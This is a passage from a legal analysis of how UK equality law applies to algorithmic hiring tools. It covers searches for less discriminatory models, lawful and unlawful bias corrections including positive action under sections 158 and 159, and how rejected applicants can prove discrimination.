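If there is no reasonable alternative, the tribunal must still weigh the employer's need against the harm. Suppose only 32% of the people the tool selected would do well, compared with 30% of all applicants. The employer would gain about seven good candidates, while 70 fewer women would get through than if women passed at the men's rate. On Lord Nicholls's approach, that benefit looks too small to justify the disadvantage. If the tool found 198 good candidates and no alternative found nearly as many, the employer would have a much better case, especially for a job where poor work is dangerous and later hiring stages would not reveal it.

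### The limits of a search

Critics of a duty to search object that the search might never end, because another model might always be better. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) partly support this objection in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to do it quickly in every case. But they also proved that a developer who knew everything about the population could quickly find a model very close to the best. Real developers know much less, though they can use many practical methods to reduce disparity. Kelly-Lyth describes necessity as requiring the least discriminatory option available. An employer could hardly ever prove that literally, so the reasonable necessity standard in *Lax* is more workable.

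Employers may also argue that reducing the gap must make a tool less accurate when fewer women than men would do the job well. In the variation where 195 of the 1,000 women and 300 of the 1,000 men would do it well, a perfect tool would select exactly those people. Equalising the selection rates would make that tool less accurate, because it would have to add 105 women who would not do well or drop 105 men who would. But a tool that already makes hundreds of mistakes may be able to reduce the gap without losing accuracy.

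Laufer and colleagues calculated where the conflict begins. They measure a model's usefulness as

U = TPR − λ × FPR,

where TPR is the share of good applicants selected, FPR is the share of other applicants selected, and λ is the weight the employer gives to the second figure. A model with equal selection rates and at least the same usefulness exists whenever the current model's U is no higher than

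U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and other applicants, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of men and women who would do well. With λ set at 1, U* = 1 − min[1,000/495, 1,000/1,505] × 0.105, or about 0.93. The employer's tool selects 198 of the 495 good applicants and 132 of the 1,505 others, so its U is 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.31. This is far below 0.93, the point at which equal selection rates would have to reduce U. However, the proof relies on knowing which applicants would do well, which a developer does not know. It shows that the trade-off is not inevitable, but it does not give the employer a better model.

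Claimants can also overstate their case. Laufer and colleagues show that somebody with the right records can nearly always construct a rule that looks better than the employer's model on past applicants. For example, a rule could select everyone who did well in the old data and every applicant in the new data. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but no employer could use it. More realistic models can also fit known applicants closely and fail with new ones. A tribunal should therefore ask how an alternative is likely to perform in future, and be wary of one that is much more complicated than the employer's model.

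Their own experiments produced modest gains. They retrained each model up to 100 times, picked the version with the smallest gap, and tested it on fresh data. On American income data, the gap fell by about 4.5 percentage points for a simple type of model and by about one point for a more accurate type, which also became slightly more useful. On a much smaller set of German credit data, where the gap was already small, they found no significant improvement. These searches changed only the random choices and the sample of training data. The Upstart monitor also changed the features, so an employer that only retrains the same model has done a limited search.

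An employer that searches honestly can also reject the least discriminatory model. For the more accurate type of model on the income data, the version with the smallest gap in the first test had the smallest gap on fresh data only about 37% of the time. Black and colleagues suggest that finding and rejecting a less discriminatory model could be evidence against a firm, while Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for having considered one. A tribunal could reconcile these positions by looking at what the employer knew when it chose its model. Kelly-Lyth notes that a justified practice may stop being justified, so if later monitoring shows that the rejected model would have been fairer, the employer can no longer rely on its earlier ignorance.

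### Who has to search, and how far

In American law, once the employer has shown a business need for its practice, the claimant generally has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Black and colleagues want firms to show that they made a reasonable search for alternatives, because firms have the data and already test different versions of a model. British law is closer to this proposal because the employer has to prove its whole justification. Kelly-Lyth argues that an employer should use a less biased but equally accurate system if it can reasonably obtain one, and should arguably ensure that somebody has made reasonable efforts to remove bias. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024), which discusses Dutch law, similarly suggests that proportionality could depend on whether a company had investigated other options as well as it could.

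Still, *Lax* does not require an employer to rule out every possible alternative, so a claimant should name one if she can, though she does not have to build it. She could ask why the employer never tried the tool without its deduction for career gaps, or never asked the vendor for the selection rates of its other versions. The employer would then have to explain its decision with evidence.

Black and colleagues would expect a firm to have a way of knowing applicants' protected characteristics, measure the disparity before and during use, look for alternatives, record why it stopped looking, and decide when it will adopt a better model. They would expect more effort where the disparity is larger, which fits Lord Nicholls's approach. Using information about applicants' sex to choose or adjust a model raises a separate legal question.

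Hays and colleagues offer a rule for deciding when to stop. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of reducing the gap by one percentage point. The developer can stop when

b × expected further reduction in the gap ≤ c.

If training another model costs £5 and reducing the gap by one point is worth £10,000, the developer should keep training models until the next one is likely to reduce the gap by no more than 0.0005 of a point. Nobody knows the expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit that is very likely to be correct. The developer could show this calculation to a court. In experiments with this method, each new model brought only tiny gains after about 60 had been trained, and sometimes after fewer than ten.

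A tribunal cannot use the rule to decide how much a fairer result is worth, but it can use it to infer how much the employer valued one. If an employer stopped when another £5 model would probably have cut the gap by a tenth of a point, it was treating a whole point as worth no more than £50. A tribunal might find that hard to reconcile with the employer's claim to have taken the problem seriously. The calculation covers only the kind of retraining the developer tried, so it cannot rule out that different features or a different target variable would have helped.

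Many employers buy a tool they cannot retrain, but they may still have some influence over it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a vendor whose models scored applicants on how they played online games. Pymetrics had at least 50 of each client's current employees play the games, then trained the client's model to recognise applicants who played like them. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees, and it could have asked to see the effect of choosing others. An employer that uses a general-purpose language model can compare different instructions or remove applicants' names. Hays and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could also apply to a search through many versions of an instruction. A firm that hires two people a year could not reasonably do much of this, but it could ask the vendor what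 testing it had done and compare the answer with another vendor's.

### Biased software and more biased managers

Employers often say that a tool is fairer than the people it replaced. Kelly-Lyth tests this argument with two employers whose managers' evaluations already produce unequal results. Employer A replaces the evaluations with a tool and considers its scores when deciding on promotions. The tool gives women lower scores on average, but it is less biased than the managers at either firm. Employer B has read about biased algorithms and keeps its managers' evaluations.

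Kelly-Lyth quotes Hacker's view that, if an employer uses the least biased algorithm available, proportionality should depend on whether the algorithm "significantly and verifiably reduces bias" compared with human decisions. If it does, Hacker would treat the tool as proportionate even if its training data were biased. If a woman at employer A challenged its tool, Kelly-Lyth thinks the employer would probably win, as long as the tool was a suitable way of measuring performance.

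A woman at employer B challenges the managers' evaluations. If the employer knew about the bias, rejected the tool and did nothing else, a tribunal might decide that the evaluations were not necessary. Kelly-Lyth points out that employer B has alternatives to automation. It could train its managers to recognise bias or give their evaluations less weight. Employer A should consider the same measures before it relies on a biased tool. The woman at employer B may also have a direct discrimination claim if a manager's bias affected the decision about her.

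The invented example shows how much depends on Hacker's condition that the employer already uses the least biased algorithm. Suppose recruiters used to read all 2,000 applications and put through 120 women and 210 men, 55% of whom did the job well.

| Method | Women put through | Men put through | Women's rate as a share of men's | Good performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 120 | 210 | 0.57 | 182 |
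| Original tool | 130 | 200 | 0.65 | 198 |
| Alternative model | 145 | 185 | 0.78 | 195 |

The original tool is fairer and more accurate than the recruiters, but a less biased algorithm is available. Improving on the recruiters does not make the tool necessary when the vendor could supply a better one at little cost.

Without the alternative model, evidence that the tool was less biased than the employer's own recruiters would help the employer a great deal. An employer that never recorded whom its recruiters selected cannot verify that the tool reduced bias. Figures from another company would be a poor substitute, since its recruiters' prejudices and its applicants may have been different. Even good evidence should not end the inquiry. As Kelly-Lyth reads him, Hacker implies that the final balance no longer matters once the employer has chosen the least discriminatory option, because its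 interests and those of the group no longer conflict. But under *Homer* the balance is a separate stage, and the least harmful way of meeting a trivial need can still do too much harm.

A claimant might instead propose using human recruiters. They would need 200 hours, or less than four hours for each of the 54 job offers, and after *Lax* a tribunal need not accept an employer's assertion that this is impossible. In this example, though, returning to the recruiters would leave women worse off, so the claimant would need evidence that better training or clearer criteria would make the recruiters fairer. Having a recruiter check the tool's recommendations may not help much either, because participants in the University of Washington experiment largely followed biased recommendations.

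### One tool used by many employers

A widely used tool can reject the same applicant at several companies, which a prejudiced recruiter at one company cannot do. Bommasani and colleagues examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. More than one company used the same model in 42 cases. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. But in a comparable study of fictitious applications to 108 American companies, the pattern of repeated rejections was about what chance would produce.

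When the researchers tested 939 real applicants against 495 models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, applicants would have had to apply for about 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The study also found racial disparities that were not visible in the overall figures. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes the American four-fifths rule. However, about 11% of the individual positions tested failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. These findings concern race, but they are a good reason for an employer not to rely on a vendor's average figures for women across all its clients.

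It is harder to say how a tribunal should weigh repeated rejection in a sex discrimination claim. Suppose that five employers each select 13% of female applicants and 20% of male applicants at screening. If their decisions are independent, a woman who applies to all five has a 50% chance of being rejected by all of them, and a man has a 33% chance. If all five use the same model and cut-off, and the model scores each person the same way every time, the chances rise to 87% and 80%. Sharing a model increases the risk for both sexes, and by more percentage points for men, so repeated rejection is not in itself a particular disadvantage to women.

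A woman who loses one interview because of a career gap can apply elsewhere, but if the main employers in her trade use the same tool, the same deduction will count against her each time. This can make the disadvantage more serious, and on Lord Nicholls's approach the justification should then be stronger. An employer could object that it does not control what its competitors buy, and that its tool should not become unlawful because another company starts using it. It may be fairest for the tribunal to consider how easily the claimant could find similar work elsewhere, without holding one employer responsible for the others' rejections. *Lax* and *Brookes* each concerned only one employer, so they do not settle this question.

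Widespread use of a tool also affects how much searching for a less discriminatory alternative is reasonable. A vendor with 156 clients can test alternative models once and spread the cost across those clients, so each would find it harder to argue that looking for a fairer version was too expensive.

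## Whether an employer may correct a model by taking sex into account

An employer that finds its screening tool disadvantages women has good reason to change it, because it may be unable to justify the tool if a fairer version was available. But some changes are themselves unlawful. If an employer puts a woman through and rejects a man with the same score, it treats him less favourably because of his sex, and it cannot defend this as proportionate, even if its intentions were good. Sargeant and Magnusson quote Lord Phillips in *JFS*, who said that preferring a racial minority might be justified in some circumstances but would still discriminate against everyone else.

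An employer can count the women and men its tool selects with little legal risk, but setting different cut-offs for them is legally very risky. The risk of other corrections depends mostly on whether a woman and a man with the same application would still get the same result.

### Measuring results and changing features

Comparing selection rates changes nobody's result, so it is not less favourable treatment. The ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to test regularly for biased outputs, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO also expects employers to take steps to reduce bias and suggests that they consider monthly reviews. But the ICO enforces data protection law, so its expectations do not determine which corrections the Equality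 Act allows.

Removing a feature is also fairly safe. In the invented example, 300 women and 100 men lose points for career gaps, and all 400 benefit if the employer drops the deduction. Some men with unbroken careers will then miss out, but women with the same applications would too, so these men have no direct discrimination claim. It should not matter that the employer made the change to help women. Otherwise, an employer that abolished a minimum height because it excluded women would be liable to tall men who lost their places to shorter applicants.

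The difficulty with removing features is more practical than legal. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that a model may reproduce the same association through less obvious features, and that removing useful information can make its predictions worse. An employer can instead reduce a feature's weight, and the legal position is the same as long as the new weight applies to everyone.

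### Retraining the model

A developer can also use data on sex during training but not when the model scores applicants. Suppose the training data cover 900 men and 100 women. Ordinary training keeps the total error low, so the model will mostly fit the men. Counting each woman's record nine times gives the two groups equal weight. Weerts and colleagues cite the American legal scholar Pauline Kim, who regards such methods as removing bias from a process that would otherwise be unfair. Weerts and colleagues add that the model may become more accurate for women without becoming less accurate for men.

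Reweighting can have side effects. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women in these records had good ratings, reweighting lowers the overall rate of good ratings from 58% to 50%. The model will therefore tend to give lower scores, and an employer that kept its old cut-off would reject more applicants of both sexes.

A fairness constraint acts on the gap itself. One version adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

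prediction error + λ × (women's average score − men's average score)².

If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ produces a smaller gap, usually with some loss of accuracy. The finished model does not need an applicant's sex as an input, so a woman and a man who submit the same application get the same score. A man it rejects cannot say that it would have accepted him if he were a woman. He could argue that the employer chose this model because of sex, but the same argument would apply to the employer that abolished its height limit.

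His argument is stronger if the constraint has produced an irrelevant preference for women. Training might close the gap by shrinking the deduction for career breaks, or by adding points for playing netball. Shrinking the deduction removes a disadvantage, but netball has nothing to do with the work, and the model rewards it only because most people who play it are women. Men could challenge the netball bonus as an indirectly discriminatory PCP. If the employer knew what the bonus was for and kept it, men could also argue that it was a deliberate way of selecting women and therefore direct discrimination. An employer should therefore check both whether a constrained model closed the gap and how it did so.

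Equal selection rates are also harder to defend if women and men in the pool are not equally likely to do the job well. Weerts and colleagues call the result a "hidden" quota, because the model has to misclassify more people in one group to make the rates equal. This objection does not apply to the main invented example, where 300 women and 300 men would do the job well, but it would apply to the variation where only 195 of the women would.

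Keeping sex as a feature when the model scores applicants is riskier still. There are good reasons to do this in medicine, where heart disease can present differently in women and a model that knows a patient's sex may diagnose both sexes better. Sargeant and Magnusson think that using a protected characteristic to improve accuracy may be lawful if nobody is treated less favourably as a result. That condition is hard to meet in recruitment, where applicants compete for limited places. If sex changes the score, a woman and a man with the same application can get different scores, and one of them may lose an interview. Weerts and colleagues rely on *Test-Achats*, the case on insurance premiums, to argue that a model that simply adds points for belonging to one group is almost certainly unlawful in EU law, even if this makes the scores more accurate.

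### Separate cut-offs and the men they displace

The most direct correction is to keep the model and use different cut-offs for women and men. In the invented example, the employer could equalise the results by lowering the women's cut-off from 70 to 68 and raising the men's to 72. The table adds invented figures for applicants near the cut-off.

| Score | Women | Men | Single cut-off of 70 | Cut-offs of 68 for women and 72 for men |
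|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 or more | 100 | 165 | Both get through | Both get through |
| 70 or 71 | 30 | 35 | Both get through | Only the women get through |
| 68 or 69 | 35 | 36 | Neither gets through | Only the women get through |
| Total put through | | | 130 women, 200 men | 165 women, 165 men |

The change displaces the 35 men who scored 70 or 71. Each has a straightforward direct discrimination claim, because a woman with the same score would have got through. So does each of the 36 men who scored 68 or 69. They would have failed under the single cut-off too, but the employer still treated them less favourably than women with the same scores. The employer therefore faces 71 possible claims, although only 35 of these men lost a place. A tribunal could reflect that difference in compensation, and could also take into account that only 14% of the men who reached the next stage under the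 original process received job offers.

The employer could not defend the correction by showing that it barely reduced the quality of its hires. If 60% of the displaced men and 58% of the women who replaced them would do the job well, as in the earlier figures for applicants on either side of 70, the employer would lose less than one good candidate.

The law protects women in the same way. Many audited language models slightly favour women, and an employer that responded by setting a higher cut-off for women would face claims from those rejected as a result.

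### Positive action and the tie-break

The *Equality Act 2010* contains two exceptions that allow employers to take positive action but do not require it. Positive action means steps to help people who are disadvantaged or under-represented because of a protected characteristic. Section 158 covers general measures such as outreach, training and mentoring, as long as they are proportionate. An employer could rely on it to encourage more women to apply.

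An employer cannot use section 158 to prefer a woman to a man in recruitment, because section 159 deals with that separately. Section 159 defines recruitment as a process for deciding whether to offer someone employment, which is wide enough to include a first sift by software. The employer must reasonably think that women suffer a disadvantage connected to their sex or that their participation in an activity is disproportionately low, and must aim to remedy this. It may then prefer a woman only if:

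- she is "as qualified as" the man;
- the employer does not have a policy of treating women more favourably in recruitment; and
- preferring her is a proportionate means of achieving the aim.

Lawyers call this a tie-break. According to the explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, whether one candidate is "as qualified" as another depends on the criteria the employer uses to decide who is best for the job, which can include suitability and professional performance as well as academic qualifications. The notes also say that an employer must consider each case on its merits, and that preferring a woman to a better-qualified man because women are under-represented is direct discrimination.

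Weerts and colleagues summarise the European Court of Justice decisions behind these limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), an employer gave a woman a post over an equally qualified man because women were under-represented at that grade. The Court held that this gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for equally qualified women because the employer assessed every candidate individually and could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a university's policy of appointing a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

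### *Furlong*, where 127 candidates counted as equal

No court or tribunal in England and Wales had decided how section 159 applied before an employment tribunal heard *Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019). Mr Furlong, a white heterosexual man, applied to become a police constable in 2017, when the force received 675 applications. After an assessment centre and an interview, 127 candidates remained, and the force treated them all as equally qualified because they had passed. It gave priority first to women and to candidates who were from ethnic minorities, LGBT or disabled, and then to people who already worked for the force. It filled the remaining places in order of assessment centre scores, and put Mr Furlong on hold.

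The tribunal accepted that the force reasonably thought women, ethnic minorities and gay, lesbian and bisexual people were under-represented, and that increasing diversity was a legitimate aim. About 32% of its officers were women. But the force did not meet the other three conditions.

The candidates were not equally qualified. The interviewers described some on their forms as excellent and others as weak or not ready for the role, and one candidate had scored 27 out of 33. The tribunal called it a fallacy to treat them all as equal, and found that the pass/fail interview had set an "artificially low threshold". The force also undermined its own case by using scores to choose among the remaining candidates.

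The tribunal found that the force had a policy, because it had planned in advance to take people with the chosen characteristics first. It also found that the policy was not proportionate. Earlier measures, such as outreach and a course for potential applicants, were already having some effect, and the proportion of female officers had risen from 29.2% in 2015 to 32.8% in 2018. The force had not properly assessed those measures before it tried something more drastic. The tribunal concluded that Furlong would have got the job without the positive action, and it upheld his claim of direct discrimination on grounds of sex, race and sexual orientation.

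*Furlong* does not bind other tribunals, but in *Turner-Robson and others v The Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) another tribunal also found that a police force had gone too far. Baker McKenzie's *Promotion of minority ethnic employee without any competitive process was unlawful* explains that the force gave a detective inspector's job to a minority ethnic sergeant without letting three white officers apply. The tribunal treated this as a case under section 159.

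### Whether close scores can count as a tie

An employer with a screening tool might argue that applicants with nearly the same score are equally qualified. Weerts and colleagues suggest that a preference within a narrow band, such as scores no more than 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, might be lawful if the scores are an adequate measure of merit. Official guidance quoted in *Furlong* offers some support, as it recognises some flexibility in what counts as equal merit and cites a European adviser's opinion that absolute equality between two candidates is a fiction. But the Government Equalities Office said that, in a test with a pass mark of 70%, it would generally be wrong to treat candidates who score 71% and 91% as equal.

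In the invented example, a band from 68 to 71 is much narrower than that. The employer also has evidence that the tool barely distinguishes people on either side of 70. Its case is better than that of Cheshire Police, which ignored evidence of real differences. But the same evidence makes the single cut-off of 70 harder to defend against a claim by a woman who scored 69.

The condition about policies is a bigger obstacle. Once the 265 applicants who score 72 or more have places, 65 of the 330 places remain for the band, which contains 65 women and 71 men. If the software automatically prefers women within the band, they get all 65 places, which is the same result as with separate cut-offs. Such a rule is a policy of preferring women, even if it is called a tie-break.

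To use section 159 lawfully, a recruiter would have to compare these 136 applicants individually. At six minutes each, that would take less than 14 hours. The recruiter would probably find differences that the scores did not reflect, so there would be fewer real ties. Section 159 is therefore more useful for choosing between two finalists than for correcting an automated sift.

### The argument that the uncorrected model was never neutral

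Positive action is an exception to equal treatment, so employers need it only if their correction would otherwise be unequal treatment. Weerts and colleagues argue that many corrections are not unequal treatment, because they remove discrimination already in the system. They call the assumption that the system was neutral before the correction a "neutrality fallacy", and find it in how people think about data, models and decisions.

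Data are not neutral if the target variable misrepresents what the employer wants to know. When managers underrate women, a model that predicts their ratings gives men an unfair advantage, and correcting the model only removes that advantage. A model is also not neutral if it predicts less accurately for women. Even accurate predictions can lead to different decisions. Austria's public employment service predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work and gave less support to those with the worst prospects, whereas Sweden used similar predictions to give them more.

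The argument works well when a correction exactly cancels a bias. Suppose 60% of women and 60% of men do good work, but a model trained on biased ratings infers sex from proxies and scores every man at 0.60 and every woman at 0.40. If the employer adds 0.20 to the women's scores, everyone has 0.60. Men lose only an advantage they should never have had, and a man cannot complain that a woman with equivalent qualifications did better, because their scores are equal.

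Correcting scores by sex works less well in the earlier career-gap example, where everyone with a gap scores 0.44, everyone else scores 0.52 and the cut-off is 0.5. If the employer adds 0.08 to every woman's score, all the women pass, but the 50 men with career gaps still fail. These men do the job as well as anyone else, and each would have passed if he were a woman. The original model was not neutral, but the correction gives these men a direct discrimination claim. Removing the career gap from the model would have helped both them and the women.

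A useful test is therefore whether, after the correction, a man would have done better if he had been a woman with equivalent qualifications. If so, the correction fails. Changing the target variable, improving the data or removing an irrelevant feature will usually pass. Adding points by sex passes only if the employer knows how much bias each woman's score contains, which it almost never does. Adding the average bias for women as a group would give some women too many points and others too few.

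Weerts and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from the data alone whether a gap comes from biased measurement or from real inequality, and that a developer who simply equalises selection rates may overcorrect and so move into positive action. They prefer corrections that deal with a known source of bias, ideally by choosing a better target variable. Their argument is about EU law, and no British tribunal has yet ruled on it.

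### The Dutch decision on Breeze

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about Breeze, a dating app with about 30,000 active users a month. Breeze's algorithm chose a handful of profiles to show each user per day, partly by predicting how likely two people were to like each other. The company suspected that the algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often, because most users were light-skinned and many people prefer to date within their own ethnic group. It asked the Institute whether it could change the algorithm.

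*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* reports that the Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data on skin colour and no access to photographs. Showing dark-skinned users less often was indirect discrimination, which Breeze had not tried to justify. The Institute held that users could have their own preferences but Breeze could not amplify them. Breeze was therefore not only allowed but required to correct the algorithm. This would not be positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one.

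The Institute had been stricter with Eindhoven University of Technology, which in 2019 reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. It found this unlawful, but approved a later version restricted to disciplines where fewer than 35% of the academics were women. The university was openly preferring women, whereas Breeze wanted to stop its algorithm from adding to a disadvantage.

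The Breeze decision supports Weerts and colleagues, who cite it, but it is weak authority for a British employer. The Institute's decisions are advisory even in the Netherlands. The Institute accepted Breeze's suspicion without statistical evidence and did not examine whether the company could have justified the algorithm. It also did not have to rule on a correction that used each person's skin colour. European data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, and Breeze could instead make its algorithm favour popular profiles less strongly. That change is closer to reducing a feature's weight than to setting separate cut-offs. A light-skinned user whose profile appears slightly less often also loses much less than a man whom an employer rejects.

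### What British law has not settled

British employers have had little official help with these questions. In its 2020 *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, thought it clear that a model is unlawful if it explicitly leads to less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. That year, it also asked the government for guidance on which methods of reducing bias are lawful, because some risk illegal positive discrimination. Five years later, Sargeant and Magnusson found no legal guidance in the UK on using protected characteristics in automated decisions. The government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* offers no legal assurance and refers employers to the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

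Separate cut-offs are unlawful unless they satisfy section 159, and an automatic rule almost certainly cannot satisfy it. It is much less clear whether a man could challenge a model that scores everyone by the same rule but that the employer trained or chose to help women. The comparison with abolishing a height limit suggests he should lose, at least if the model contains no irrelevant preference for women. Tribunals have also not yet decided how close two scores must be to count as a tie, or whether an employer may adjust scores by sex to cancel a bias it has measured reliably.

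This uncertainty gives employers a reason to do nothing. An employer that leaves its tool alone may face an indirect discrimination claim from a woman, but it can try to justify using the tool. If it makes the wrong correction, it may face a direct discrimination claim from a man, against which it has no justification defence. Weerts and colleagues fear that this will deter companies from trying to make their systems fairer, and they propose a positive duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Such a duty would make inaction riskier, but employers would still need to know which corrections they could lawfully make.

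## Evidence, disclosure and who is liable

Suppose one of the 870 women rejected in the invented example suspects that the tool marked her down for a career gap. She has a copy of her application and a rejection email. She does not know that 13% of women and 20% of men got through, and the employer may not have told her that it used software. The selection rates, the scores and the vendor's test results would help her most, but only the employer and the vendor have them.

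### What the claimant has to prove first

Section 136 of the *Equality Act 2010* divides the burden of proof between the claimant and the employer. If there are facts from which a tribunal could decide, "in the absence of any other explanation", that the employer broke the Act, the tribunal must find against the employer unless the employer proves otherwise. Lawyers call such facts a prima facie case. In an indirect discrimination claim, they are the provision, criterion or practice (PCP), the disadvantage to women and the claimant's own disadvantage. The employer then has to justify the PCP.

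Earlier statutes required the complainant to prove these facts, whereas section 136 requires only that "there are facts". In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court decided whether the new wording had relieved claimants of the initial burden. Mr Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria, had qualifications in computing. Between 2011 and 2015 he applied for more than 30 management and IT jobs at Royal Mail and got none. He claimed direct and indirect race discrimination. Royal Mail called two managers who knew how its recruitment generally worked as witnesses, but nobody who had rejected him.

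The employment tribunal dismissed both claims. Efobi appealed on direct discrimination, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed with him that section 136 places no burden on the claimant. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Leggatt held that the new wording only clarified that a tribunal should consider evidence from both sides at the first stage. The claimant still has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, the facts that call for an explanation.

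Until the claimant has proved a prima facie case, the tribunal must ignore both the employer's explanation and its failure to give one. An employer that cannot say why its model gave her a particular score is therefore no worse off at this stage, but it can lose the case for that reason later. Kelly-Lyth argues that a court could find a tool impossible to justify if the employer cannot explain how it works, and that in a direct discrimination claim the employer will lose if it has no non-discriminatory explanation.

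Efobi would have failed even if he had proved that the successful candidates were white and that the recruiters knew his race. Lord Leggatt, quoting an earlier judgment, said that a difference in status and a difference in treatment "only indicate a possibility of discrimination". A woman who proves only that a tool rejected her and selected a man is in the same position. For an indirect claim, she needs evidence about women as a group, usually selection rates. For a direct claim, Kelly-Lyth suggests a simulation showing that the tool would have treated a similar man better.

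Screening software changes one of the facts on which Efobi's claim failed. He had entered his town and country of birth on the online form, but Royal Mail received thousands of applications, and the tribunal saw no reason to believe that the recruiters had looked at those fields. If a language model processed the whole form, the employer could not say that those fields had been overlooked, but the claimant would still have to show that the information affected her score.

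*Efobi v Royal Mail Group*, a case note on the judgment, argues that the Supreme Court avoided the harder question of what evidence should count towards a prima facie case, and that Efobi might have won if the court had addressed it. This criticism is more serious for screening tools than for human recruiters, because applicants cannot observe a model's behaviour at all.

### Opaque systems and refusals to answer

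European judges have twice considered how a worker can prove discrimination when the employer has the evidence. In *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss* (1989, "*Danfoss*"), a Danish union challenged a company's individual pay supplements on behalf of two women. The supplements depended partly on mobility, training and seniority, but a woman could not find out why a man doing the same work earned more. The union could show only that men in the two women's wage groups earned more on average.

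The European Court of Justice held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory. The Court cited its earlier ruling against a French recruitment system so opaque that national courts could not supervise access to jobs. It also held that an employer could not justify using "mobility" to reward quality of work if this systematically gave women less, because the Court thought it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. A tribunal might treat a vague "suitability" score with similar suspicion if women consistently score lower.

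*Danfoss* is less useful to a rejected applicant than it first appears. The union in that case already knew the average pay of women and men, but not the reason for the difference. Since *Essop*, a British claimant does not have to establish the reason for a disparity either, but she does need the selection rates, and *Danfoss* does not give her a way to get them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) is closer to her problem. Ms Meister, a Russian systems engineer born in 1961, twice applied to a German company for a job as an experienced software developer. It rejected her both times without an interview or explanation. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked the German courts to order the company to produce the file of the person it had hired.

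The Court held that EU law gave her no right to know whether the company had hired anyone or on what criteria. But a refusal to give any access to information could help support a presumption of discrimination. So could the facts that the company accepted she had the expertise it had advertised for and that it did not interview her. The Court left the German judges to weigh these facts.

Both judgments date from before the end of 2020, so under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 employment tribunals must generally still follow them when interpreting British law that implemented EU directives. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court may depart from them. Kelly-Lyth describes a proposal by Gerards and Xenidis to go further than *Meister*. They suggest that, under the EU principle of effectiveness, national courts could treat a refusal to disclose how an algorithm performs as evidence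 towards a prima facie case. That argument is weaker in Britain, because general principles of EU law stopped being part of domestic law at the end of 2023.

*Meister* and *Efobi* can be reconciled. In *Efobi*, Lord Leggatt barred tribunals from drawing an inference at the first stage from an employer's failure to explain a rejection, but he did not bar every inference from an employer's silence. He said tribunals should use common sense and consider what evidence they could reasonably expect. He declined to infer that Royal Mail was hiding the race of successful candidates merely because it had not called its recruiters as witnesses. It is more suspicious for an employer to receive a precise written request for its selection rates, have the figures and refuse to supply them. A tribunal could give that refusal some weight, but a claimant would be unwise to rely on it alone.

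Until Parliament repealed it in 2014, section 138 of Britain's Equality Act provided a standard questionnaire that applicants could send to employers, and a tribunal could draw an inference if the employer did not answer within eight weeks or answered evasively. An applicant can still write to the employer, and she should ask whether software scored her, which version the employer used, and how many women and men it passed.

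### Access requests and automated decisions

Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection statute, she can ask the employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, a right she does not have under discrimination law. The copy should normally include any score the tool gave her and any notes a recruiter made. The employer has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex. It can also pause the time limit in some circumstances, an existing practice that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put into statute, according to Mondaq's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

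The reply might show that she scored 64 when the cut-off was 70, but it will not show how other women and men scored, because their scores are not her personal data. Kelly-Lyth concludes that data protection rights are too individual to provide the comparison a discrimination claim needs. She mentions mass access requests as a possible solution but says they face practical barriers.

Small sample size is one such barrier. Suppose that 40 women and 40 men make requests and share the replies, and the tool passed five of the women and eight of the men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in three. At selection rates of 13% and 20%, the claimant would need replies from about 216 women and 216 men for the gap to be statistically significant. Even then, people who volunteer may differ from other applicants.

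The rules on automated decisions changed on 5 February 2026, when most of the remaining data protection provisions of the 2025 Act came into force (ICO, *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)*, 2026). Articles 22A to 22D replaced the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which prohibited wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, subject to narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, and notes that it is not retroactive.

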